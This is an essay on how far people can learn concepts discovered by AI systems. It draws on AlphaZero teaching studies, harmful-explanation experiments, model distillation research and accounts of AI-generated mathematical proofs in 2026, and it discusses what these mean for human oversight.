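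The machines produced a lasting benefit only when a strategy was very hard for people to discover but not too hard for them to pass on. People found easier strategies without help, and lost the ones that were too hard to pass on. The benefit also disappeared if players learned from someone chosen at random instead of from the best performer. People therefore needed to recognise a better strategy as well as learn it. Players in the experiment used scores to do this, but an overseer may have no score that shows which of two AI systems gives better advice.

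A group can keep an idea that most of its members fail to learn. Suppose that all eight players in a generation try to learn a strategy from someone who has it, and each has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94 per cent, and the chance that the strategy survives four such steps is about 79 per cent. If each player has only a 10 per cent chance, the chance that the strategy survives four steps falls to about 11 per cent. A team of overseers might therefore keep a difficult concept even if it could not rely on any one member to learn it.

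The simulation assumes that discovery and transmission can vary independently, so it is not evidence that they do. Brinkmann and colleagues do give a real example of a discovery that people have not learned. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solves problems at a superhuman level, but unlike the game programs, it has not given scientists new intuitions. They use it as a tool, returning to it for each new protein.

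### When a correct explanation makes people worse

In the 1980s the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard that he called ultra-strong machine learning. A program meets it only if it expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules, and teaches it to people, whose performance then improves.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, turn this into a measurement:

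effect of the explanation = accuracy on new cases after studying the examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone

The effect can be negative under this definition. In 2018, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues reported the first demonstration of a positive effect, in which people classified new cases better after studying rules that a machine had learned. Ai and colleagues later looked for negative effects as well.

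The researchers wanted a simple but unfamiliar game, so they disguised noughts and crosses as a contest over nine territories on three islands. A player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond to lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, which a player has when they hold two territories of a winning set and the third is still free.

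Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, then studied nine practice positions and answered 15 more questions. During practice, everyone found out which of two moves was right. Half also received an explanation in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. The main results come from 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose starting scores were close to average. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect.

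| Position | The program's rule, in ordinary language | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a winning set | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs at once and leave the opponent with none | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, then use the two-move rule | Worse (p = 0.005) |

People who read an explanation of the rule for winning in three moves did worse than people who had only seen the examples, even though the rule is correct. In their 2020 preprint, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai and colleagues attribute this to people learning only part of the rule. For example, one participant made a pair when another move would have won at once. None of the participants who described their strategies in writing gave a good account of how to win in three moves, whether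 or not they had read the explanation.

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window" with two limits. It does harm if its rules are so complex that the learner would have to search through too many possibilities to acquire them. It can't help if applying the rules takes at least as much mental effort as solving the problem without them. That would explain why the one-move explanation made no difference, since anyone who knows the goal of the game can find a one-move win just as easily without it.

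They calculate the first limit from the number of different sets of rules that a learner could form:

number of possible rule sets = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

n is the number of rules in the set, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is now the number of basic ideas available, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the island game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. Ai and colleagues estimated from the participants' written answers that the online group could handle two rules and a group of students could handle four. This gives about 1,000 possible sets for the online group and about a million for the students. The method for winning in three moves has seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possible sets.

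The idea of a window is plausible and fits what psychologists have found about how few related things people can consider at once, but the experiments support it only weakly. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from written answers in the same experiments they used to test it, so it was almost bound to fit. A stronger test would measure the limit in one group of people and then predict which explanations would harm another group. The evidence of benefit is also weak. With three kinds of position to compare, a p-value of 0.028 could fairly easily come from chance, although 0.005 is harder to dismiss. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and the student group in the island game had only nine suitable members, two of whom worked without explanations.

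The harm still matters for oversight because the explanation contained no errors, so checking its accuracy would not have shown that it would mislead readers. The researchers could detect the harm only by testing what people could do after reading the explanation and comparing their results with those of a comparison group.

The researchers in this experiment also did some of the explaining, by giving the program the idea of a pair and adjusting the wording of the explanations by hand. An earlier program that was given only the legal moves and the won positions had found rules that also worked, but applying them meant looking several moves ahead. People can count pairs at a glance, which replaces some of that work. Machines will need to find such shortcuts themselves if they are to explain concepts that people don't have.

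Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a complicated strategy in smaller pieces, starting with subgoals that are short and easy to carry out. A learner who already used the two-move rule fluently could treat it as a single idea, and so would have much less to take in when learning to win in three moves. Learning these prerequisites first would take longer, but an overseer who skips them to save time may end up worse off than if she had read nothing.

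### Whether better performers are better teachers

A stronger system doesn't necessarily teach better, even though it has more to teach. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this with 118 people and a range of language models. Each person discussed with a model how to solve a problem, then carried out the solution alone. People tended to do better after working with models that scored higher on standard tests, but there were large exceptions. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a separate ability that developers would have to train for.

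Their design removes the model before the person does the work, so nobody can succeed by copying its final answer. This test is less demanding than asking people to solve a different problem later, because someone who remembers a good plan may carry it out without knowing when else to use it.

A teacher needs a sense of what her pupils will find hard, and strong models are surprisingly poor at judging this. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave more than 20 models questions from medical, English and American college-entrance exams, together with the correct answers, and asked how hard students would find each question. They compared these estimates with difficulty ratings based on how real students had done.

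They measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the questions in the right order and about 0 if it is guessing. The models averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.44, while GPT-5, a later and generally more capable model, scored 0.34. The weakest models scored close to zero, so some competence helps, but beyond a certain point more competence did not reliably improve the score. The models tended to agree with one another more than with the students, and the advanced ones rated too many questions as easy.

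Li and colleagues blame the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. More than nine-tenths of the models could answer 70 per cent of the hardest third of the medical questions, so they had few failures of their own to draw on. When the researchers told the models to answer as a weak student would, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. Averaging each model's estimates over several such roles did help, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues think it helped because averaging removes noise, not because the models had succeeded in imitating students.

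Human experts make similar mistakes. In 1999 Pamela Hinds found that experienced mobile phone users were worse than moderately experienced ones at predicting how long a beginner would take to learn a task. Li and colleagues did not ask teachers to rate the same exam questions, so we can't tell from their study whether the models were worse than people. More capable models have appeared since GPT-5, and they may not have this weakness to the same degree.

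Predicting difficulty is also only part of teaching. A tutor who misjudges what a pupil will find hard can ask a question, see where the pupil goes wrong and try again, much like the machine teachers that set exams. AlphaZero's puzzles and the explanations of the island game allowed no such exchange. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, which would show them why their plans fail.

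Models might also learn to predict difficulty from records of students' mistakes, an approach Li and colleagues did not try. Many such records exist for school mathematics, but none exist for a concept that a machine has just discovered, because nobody has tried to learn it yet. The first students will have to provide those records, so they can expect worse explanations than later students.

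## Experiments in which one model taught another

Neural networks are easier to study than people. Grandmasters and schoolchildren come to an experiment with years of learning that nobody can measure, and a person who has been taught an idea can no longer discover it. With a network, a researcher can make two copies that start with the same knowledge, let one find a strategy by trial and error, and then have the other learn it from the first. The researcher can also measure the effort each copy needed, either in training steps, each of which adjusts the numbers inside the network once, or in the total arithmetic the computers performed.

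### The student network in the AlphaZero study

Before showing AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues taught them to a network. For each candidate concept, they collected positions that illustrated it and randomly split them into teaching and test sets. The teacher was AlphaZero, and the student was an earlier version of it, because no network could learn chess from scratch with so few positions. They trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to the possible moves, then counted how often the two networks chose the same move in the test positions.

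The students in the published results had completed 16,000 iterations of self-play. After 50 epochs (passes through the teaching set), they agreed with the teacher roughly as often as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play. The 2023 preprint gave the range as 10,000 to 100,000 epochs, which would make learning from the teacher 200 to 2,000 times faster than discovery.

That ratio compares epochs with iterations of self-play, which are different units. Suppose the teaching set has 100 positions and each iteration of self-play uses 4,000. The student then studies 5,000 positions in 50 epochs, while self-play needs at least 40 million, a ratio of 8,000. But self-play was improving all of AlphaZero's chess during those iterations. If the network also learned a thousand other things as useful as this concept, the concept's share of the 40 million positions is only about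 40,000, and the ratio falls to eight. These numbers are invented, but they show that we can infer little from the count of epochs alone. That count also leaves out the work of finding the concepts and choosing positions to illustrate them.

The comparison between ways of teaching is more reliable. Other students had the same teacher but trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They improved much less on the concept than students who trained on the chosen examples, so access to a stronger player explains only part of the gain. Students who trained on the chosen examples also improved more on random positions, which suggests that they learned something broader than the concept.

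Schut and colleagues filtered out 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts, but many of these may have been things that even early versions of AlphaZero knew, rather than things that were hard to teach. The student had to play reasonable chess without knowing the concept, so they chose the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions. In the published paper, they attribute the 97.6 per cent to this rule. According to their preprint, however, students had only five epochs to learn at the filtering stage, which would also tend to exclude concepts that take longer.

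### Searching for a strategy and copying one

Researchers have made closer comparisons with language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and less if success is rare. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets about 0.08 bits per attempt on average. If it never succeeds, there are no successful attempts for training to reinforce.

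In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), researchers at an American AI company argue that reinforcement learning therefore spends most of its computation on search. Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another, skips the search because the teacher already has a strategy that works. The student can study solutions the teacher has written, or it can write its own and have the teacher grade every token. In the second method, which the company calls on-policy distillation, the grade is:

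penalty for a token = log(probability the student gave it) − log(probability the teacher gives it)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher gives it 0.5 per cent, the penalty is log 100. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. One example problem is to work out how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, which the student treats as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases where the student goes wrong but not the wrong number at the end, because that number follows from what came before. The penalties therefore locate the student's mistake as well as signalling that it made one.

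Thinking Machines used this method to compare discovery with learning in a single network. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It then distilled the improved model back into a copy of the original, so the learner started with the same abilities as the discoverer. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final score on AIME, a mathematics competition for able American high-school students, and distillation reached that score in fewer than ten. Distillation also worked with fewer and shorter attempts per step, so it used 50 to 100 times less computation in total.

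The saving excludes the training of the teacher, which here was the whole reinforcement-learning run. With only one student, training both models therefore takes slightly more than discovery alone, but the run adds little per student when there are many, as with the work on the potter's chart. Neither side of the comparison includes pretraining, in which the model learned language and most of its mathematics from an enormous amount of text. Adding pretraining to both sides would bring the ratio much closer to one, as adding Newton's schooling would.

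It is also doubtful that the student learned a new concept. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a single problem, an exercise on limits, 5,120 graded attempts at it brought the student close to the teacher's AIME score. One exercise can't teach the geometry and number theory that AIME requires, so the student must already have known most of the mathematics. It probably picked up a better way of working, such as writing out more steps or checking them. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a student adopted its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, without being rewarded for correct answers and without performing worse.

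### Worked solutions and personal feedback

The advantage is smaller in tests with larger teachers. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small model with reinforcement learning and, from a similar starting point, with on-policy distillation from a larger teacher. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 processor hours, and the model scored 67.6 per cent on AIME. Distillation took 1,800 hours, and the model scored 74.4 per cent. The hours don't include training the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) still cites this tenfold difference, and says laboratories attribute it to the feedback on every token.

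Thinking Machines also estimated how much computation each form of distillation needs to raise a model's AIME score from 60 to 70 per cent. The table gives these estimates in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

| Method | Running the teacher | Training the student | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More worked solutions, up to two million in all | 340 | 150 | 490 |
| The teacher grades the student's own attempts | 8.4 | 8.2 | 16.6 |

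Explanation in these experiments consists of running the teacher, which takes about half of the total computation when the teacher grades students' attempts and more than two-thirds when it writes worked solutions. Any number of students can use the same solutions, while a teacher has to grade each student's attempts separately. Even so, training with grading takes only about a ninth as much computation as training on worked solutions if producing the solutions isn't counted, and about a thirtieth if it is.

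The company roughly estimates that reinforcement learning needs about as much computation as training a student on the worked solutions. If that is right, learning from solutions saves no computation over searching for them, and it takes more once the computation used to write the solutions is included. This surprising result rests on an extrapolation, since nobody in this experiment trained a student on two million solutions. The early solutions are also much more useful than the later ones. The first 400,000 brought the student to 60 per cent, and another 1.6 million would add only an estimated ten points.

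Grading works only if the student's attempts sometimes resemble what the teacher would write. A student that knows nothing about a subject hardly ever produces the right words for the teacher to approve, so the student in this experiment trained on 400,000 worked solutions before the grading began. Token-by-token grading is also surprisingly brittle on long tasks, according to *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a note on the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, which proposes a fix.

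### What a small model could not find alone

DeepSeek taught smaller models using only worked solutions from R1, a large model that had learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained six smaller models on 800,000 examples for two or three epochs. These models did better than the small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports. Of two models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base, the one taught by R1 scored about 73 per cent on AIME and the one trained with reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent.

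These scores compare the two methods' results, not the resources each used, and R1 is far larger than the models it taught. A small model may be unable to find some of R1's strategies at all. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. It concludes that reinforcement learning stays within the limits of what the base model can already do. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed clearly ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

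For that small model, as for a teenager who can learn calculus but would never have invented it, discovery may take unlimitedly more effort than learning. I think this finding applies to training runs of ordinary length, because later in 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that much longer reinforcement learning let a small model solve problems its base model never solved.

### When the teacher is too far ahead

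Weak students may learn less from stronger teachers, even though those teachers have more to pass on. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. In one comparison, the teachers were two 32-billion-parameter models, one that wrote long solutions with frequent backtracking and one that wrote short solutions. In another, the teachers had 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores of the six Qwen students on five mathematics tests.

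| Student's size (billions of parameters) | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The three smallest students did better with short solutions and the three largest with long ones. Four models from Meta's Llama family followed the same pattern. The size of the teacher made less difference for the small students. Some of the differences are too small to mean anything, because AIME has only 30 problems and one more correct answer raises a student's average by about 0.7 points.

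Small models' trouble with long solutions may not be due to their size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with them than a general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that small models often lack the knowledge that strong reasoning requires. They also found that training on long solutions or a large teacher's work mostly changed how likely students were to use words like "wait" and "but", which suggests that students pick up the style of careful reasoning more easily than the reasoning itself.

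The effect also appears outside mathematics problems. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) measured how well student models predict text after learning from teachers of different quality. Better teachers helped up to a point, after which improving the teacher further made the student worse. As the teacher improved, the student could match it less closely. People who read the correct three-move rule in the island game had a similar problem, although they, unlike the student models, could have ignored the explanation.

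One remedy is to simplify most of the reasoning. Li and colleagues gave the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student one long solution for every four short ones, and it averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone and 40.3 for long ones alone. It had averaged only 33.5 with solutions from a model distilled from R1, a strong reasoner. The researchers report this mixture because it did best among those they tried, so its score may be slightly inflated. A Llama model of the same size gained about two points.

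Another remedy is an intermediate teacher. In 2019 Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues distilled a large image-recognition network into a medium-sized one, and then distilled that into a small one. The small network did somewhat better than when it learned directly from the large one. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposes that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. If such a rule holds, developers could choose a teacher without trying many. An intermediate teacher takes extra computation to train, however, and can pass on only what it learned.

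### What carries over to people

The amounts of practice in these experiments don't carry over to people. A person who spent ten minutes on each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would need 67 years of full-time work to go through them once. At the same pace, the 5,120 attempts at a single exercise would take more than 850 hours. Yet the grandmasters may have learned something from 12 or 16 puzzles, so people can evidently learn from far fewer examples than these networks did. The ratio of discovery to learning could be higher or lower for people, and we can't tell which from the network experiments.

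Networks also receive a kind of instruction that people can't. The AlphaZero student received the teacher's probabilities for the possible moves, while a grandmaster saw only the moves. The student was also an earlier version of the same network, so it probably represented positions similarly. Schut and colleagues warn in their preprint that teaching an AI may differ from teaching people. Thinking Machines compares distillation to science, where a discovery is easy to pass on in words, and contrasts it with sport, where people need long practice. I think sport is the better comparison for these experiments, because the students learned from thousands of corrected attempts and not from a statement of the idea. If so, we can learn little from the experiments about how much effort a good verbal explanation could save.

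Learning something new rarely damages what people already know, which gives them an advantage over networks. When Thinking Machines trained a model on only the company's own documents, its score on questions about them rose from 18 to 43 per cent, but its score for following instructions fell from 85 to 45 per cent. The company needed a further round of distillation to repair most of this kind of damage.

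The findings about prerequisites and feedback seem more likely to apply to people, because classroom experiments have had similar results. An overseer might therefore learn more from a system that gives feedback on her attempts than from a long record of its reasoning.

Distillation measures success by how closely the student agrees with the teacher. A student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies the teacher's mistakes, and grading by the teacher's own probabilities can't reveal them. An overseer who learned this way would tend to approve whatever the system approved.

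## How long mathematicians take to absorb new proofs

Difficult proofs are fairly good evidence of what it takes able people to learn from a written argument. Mathematicians usually have to learn a new proof from one finished document, whereas networks can learn from thousands of graded attempts. The readers are experts in the field, and the dates of the lectures, corrections and books that follow a proof show roughly how long they took to understand it.

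A reader can check that a proof is valid without understanding why the theorem is true. For example, she can confirm with 99 additions that the first hundred odd numbers, from 1 to 199, add up to 10,000, and still have no idea why the total is exactly 100 × 100. If she instead draws one dot, adds three dots around it to make a square of four, then adds five more to make a square of nine, she can see that each odd number of dots forms the border that turns one square into the next. She then understands the total and can apply the same idea to other sums, such as the first thousand odd numbers, which add up to 1,000 × 1,000.

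### Perelman and Mochizuki

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere, apart from stretching, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman proved that it must, in three papers he posted online between November 2002 and July 2003. The papers came to about 68 pages and left out many details. Three pairs of mathematicians then wrote full accounts, whose 2006 versions were roughly 190, 330 and 470 pages long. The pairs filled in missing steps and corrected small mistakes but found no serious error, and by August 2006 most specialists accepted the proof.

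Nobody recorded the hours, so these figures are rough guesses. If Perelman worked on the problem for seven years at 2,000 hours a year, he spent 14,000 hours finding the proof. If the six authors each gave it half their time for three years, they spent 18,000 hours explaining it, which is more than he spent finding it, as Olah and Carter would expect. If a well-prepared graduate student can now learn the proof from one of the long accounts in 1,000 hours, discovering it took 14 times as long as learning it.

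Shinichi Mochizuki, who works in Kyoto, posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture in 2012. The conjecture is that when whole numbers with no common factor satisfy a + b = c, c is only rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. For 5 + 27 = 32, that product is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, Mochizuki had worked alone for 20 years on the theory behind it, and he wrote pages of cryptic definitions and then very short proofs in which he stated that the result followed from them. He refused to travel abroad to discuss it. Mathematicians held workshops on the theory in 2015 and 2016, but *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) reports that none of them led to an understanding of it.

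Outside experts took six years to get into the details. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki in Japan and concluded that one step had a gap nobody could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had treated different objects as identical. A journal he edits published the proof in 2021, though its other editors said he took no part in the decision. In 2025 a self-taught mathematician claimed to have used the theory to shrink one of the subject's most complex proofs to a single page. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most specialists still consider the conjecture open, and that Mochizuki and Stix refuse to discuss it with journalists. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028, partly so that people can discuss the wider field without taking a side.

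Perelman's readers already knew most of the concepts he used. His proof relied on Ricci flow, an equation that evens out the curvature of a space much as heat evens out in a metal bar. Richard Hamilton had introduced it in 1982, and some specialists had spent years on it. Mochizuki's readers, by contrast, had to learn a new set of concepts before they could tell whether the effort was worthwhile. Perelman also toured American universities in the spring of 2003, lecturing and answering questions at length. He helped, among others, two of the people who later wrote expositions of his proof.

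Perelman's first paper also contained theorems about Ricci flow that specialists could check and use in their own work without accepting the rest. This gave them early confirmation that they were reading the paper correctly. Outsiders reading Mochizuki's theory found no widely accepted result of this kind before they reached the disputed step.

We can't use the years since 2012 to measure how long Mochizuki's idea takes to learn. If Scholze and Stix are right, the proof fails, so nobody can learn why it works. For about six years, readers could not tell whether it was wrong or correct but badly explained. Both cases are also extreme, since most proofs get through refereeing in a few months to two years.

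### What a computer check can settle

Experts sometimes can't finish checking a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that spheres can't be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were "99%" sure. Hales and his collaborators then worked from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check every step.

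Most mathematicians who check proofs by computer now use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. A large part of the software translates what the user writes into elementary logical steps. A small part, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones and a few axioms. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who confirms that a company's accounts add up without needing to know its business.

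Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Only the first needs mathematical judgement, and answering it requires understanding the theorem but not the proof. The last is a real concern, as Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions a bug in the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the usual safeguard, which is to run the proof through kernels written by different people in different languages, since these are unlikely to share a bug.

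A Lean check can therefore make a stated theorem nearly certain for people who have no idea why it holds, as the 99 additions did. It can also help people understand a proof. In 2020 Scholze asked for help with one of his proofs because, as Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports, nobody else knew the area well enough to check it. A team confirmed the critical part in half a year. Scholze wrote that he had been unable to keep all the objects in his head at once, and that the project taught him what made the proof work. But people wrote the Lean code for that project, and they had to understand each step well enough to write it.

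### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In 2026 AI systems began to write both the proofs and the code. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluids can break down, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and that another model took 17 hours to put the result into Lean.

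De Moura says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof passed the checkers mathematicians had built for themselves. People still argued about whether it answered the original question. The problem has several official versions, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that OpenAI claimed to have solved two of them, with a solution that includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Lean can't determine whether that is the version people cared about. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

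On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 4,000 attempts took that much, the total is about 32 hours per family.

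Mathematicians could not quickly tell how much of this was right. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that about 300 results had a Lean version, and that some researchers found nonsensical explanations or results that others had already proved. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

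Some of the manuscripts were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. This is only one reader's reaction to one paper, but he was an expert who badly wanted to know the answer. According to The Indian Express's *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the whole release and called for "a vision of science that centres human understanding".

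One manuscript did much better. In it, OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, and the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. People edited this manuscript for readability, which they did not do for most of the others. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the 49-page argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

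Half a page is enough only for readers who share Radziwiłł's background, and the proof suited those readers. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof "uses a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had never put together. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero also combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

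Other mathematicians built on the result. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared within the month. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) gave an argument based on numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are fractions. Its bound of 599/600 is much weaker than 7/8, but people often accept a weaker bound in exchange for a simpler proof. I think this is the clearest case so far of mathematicians taking a reusable idea from a machine's proof, though it isn't conclusive, because by late 2026 an AI system could have done much of the work on a follow-up paper.

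### The Riemann proof

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude in about six weeks. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof, and one independent checker had needed 28 minutes to check the code. But Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. He estimated that a version in ordinary language would run to 250,000 pages, though WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later called this figure a joke.

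The length of a proof's code is a poor guide to how hard the idea is to learn. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up 129 pages, and Claude's Lean version is 13 million lines long, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Much of that code must cover older mathematics that Wiles could cite. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describe how the Riemann proof quickly shrank.

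| Date in 2026 | Version of the proof | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17.4 million lines |
| 25 November | Shortened Lean code by Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude | 76,000 lines |
| By early December | Two accounts in ordinary mathematical language, written largely with AI | 1,155 and 1,687 pages |
| By early December | Michael Rubinstein's outline of the main argument | 15 steps |
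| 2 December | Olga Holtz's note, written with help from ChatGPT | 6 pages |

Holtz's six pages explain only part of the proof. She defines a weighted sum over prime numbers, samples it at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that if a certain average of it never grows too fast, the Riemann hypothesis must be true. A zero in the wrong place would make the sum swing upwards strongly enough to break the limit on growth. She relies on the Lean code for the hardest part, which is proving that the average stays within that limit. A careful reader of her note can understand why the limit implies the hypothesis, but has to trust that the limit holds.

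Rubinstein's outline gives some idea of what the rest involves. In a central step described by Root.cz, the proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. The simplest example of this conflict is that a whole number divisible by a million and smaller than a million can only be zero. Number theorists have used such conflicts for more than a century, so they should recognise this part of the argument fairly easily. Nobody had fully reviewed the two long accounts by early December, and we don't yet know how many people can use the method on a new problem.

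People can use the theorem without understanding any of this. Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the proof made them unconditional at once. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) cites Alpöge's theorem by its name in the code and the exact version of the file. Anyone relying on the theorem is much like Alice with her chemistry textbook, although this source is unusually trustworthy. Radziwiłł objects that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it (remark collected in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

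Machine proofs may be hard to learn from partly because they leave out the failed approaches. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, uses the word "penumbra" for the knowledge that surrounds a proof, according to Superinteressante. Someone who has spent years on a problem knows which approaches fail, which steps matter and which are routine, and some of this gets into their writing. Tao said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically", and compared the method to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He said this soon after the announcement, before most of the shorter versions existed.

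In a 1994 essay on proof and progress, William Thurston recalled that he had once proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field. They expected him to leave little for others to prove, and he had not done much to explain the thinking behind his theorems. He later put far more effort into explaining his ideas about three-dimensional spaces, including the conjecture that Perelman eventually proved.

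If we count only people's time, understanding the Riemann proof will probably take longer than finding it did. Alpöge's six weeks, at 50 hours a week, come to 300 hours. If twenty mathematicians each spend that long producing a good explanation, the total is 6,000 hours, not counting readers' time. Learning could still take less effort than discovery overall, because Claude's computation and the earlier work of number theorists also belong to the discovery. But human time, which used to go mostly into discovery, may now go mostly into explanation and learning.

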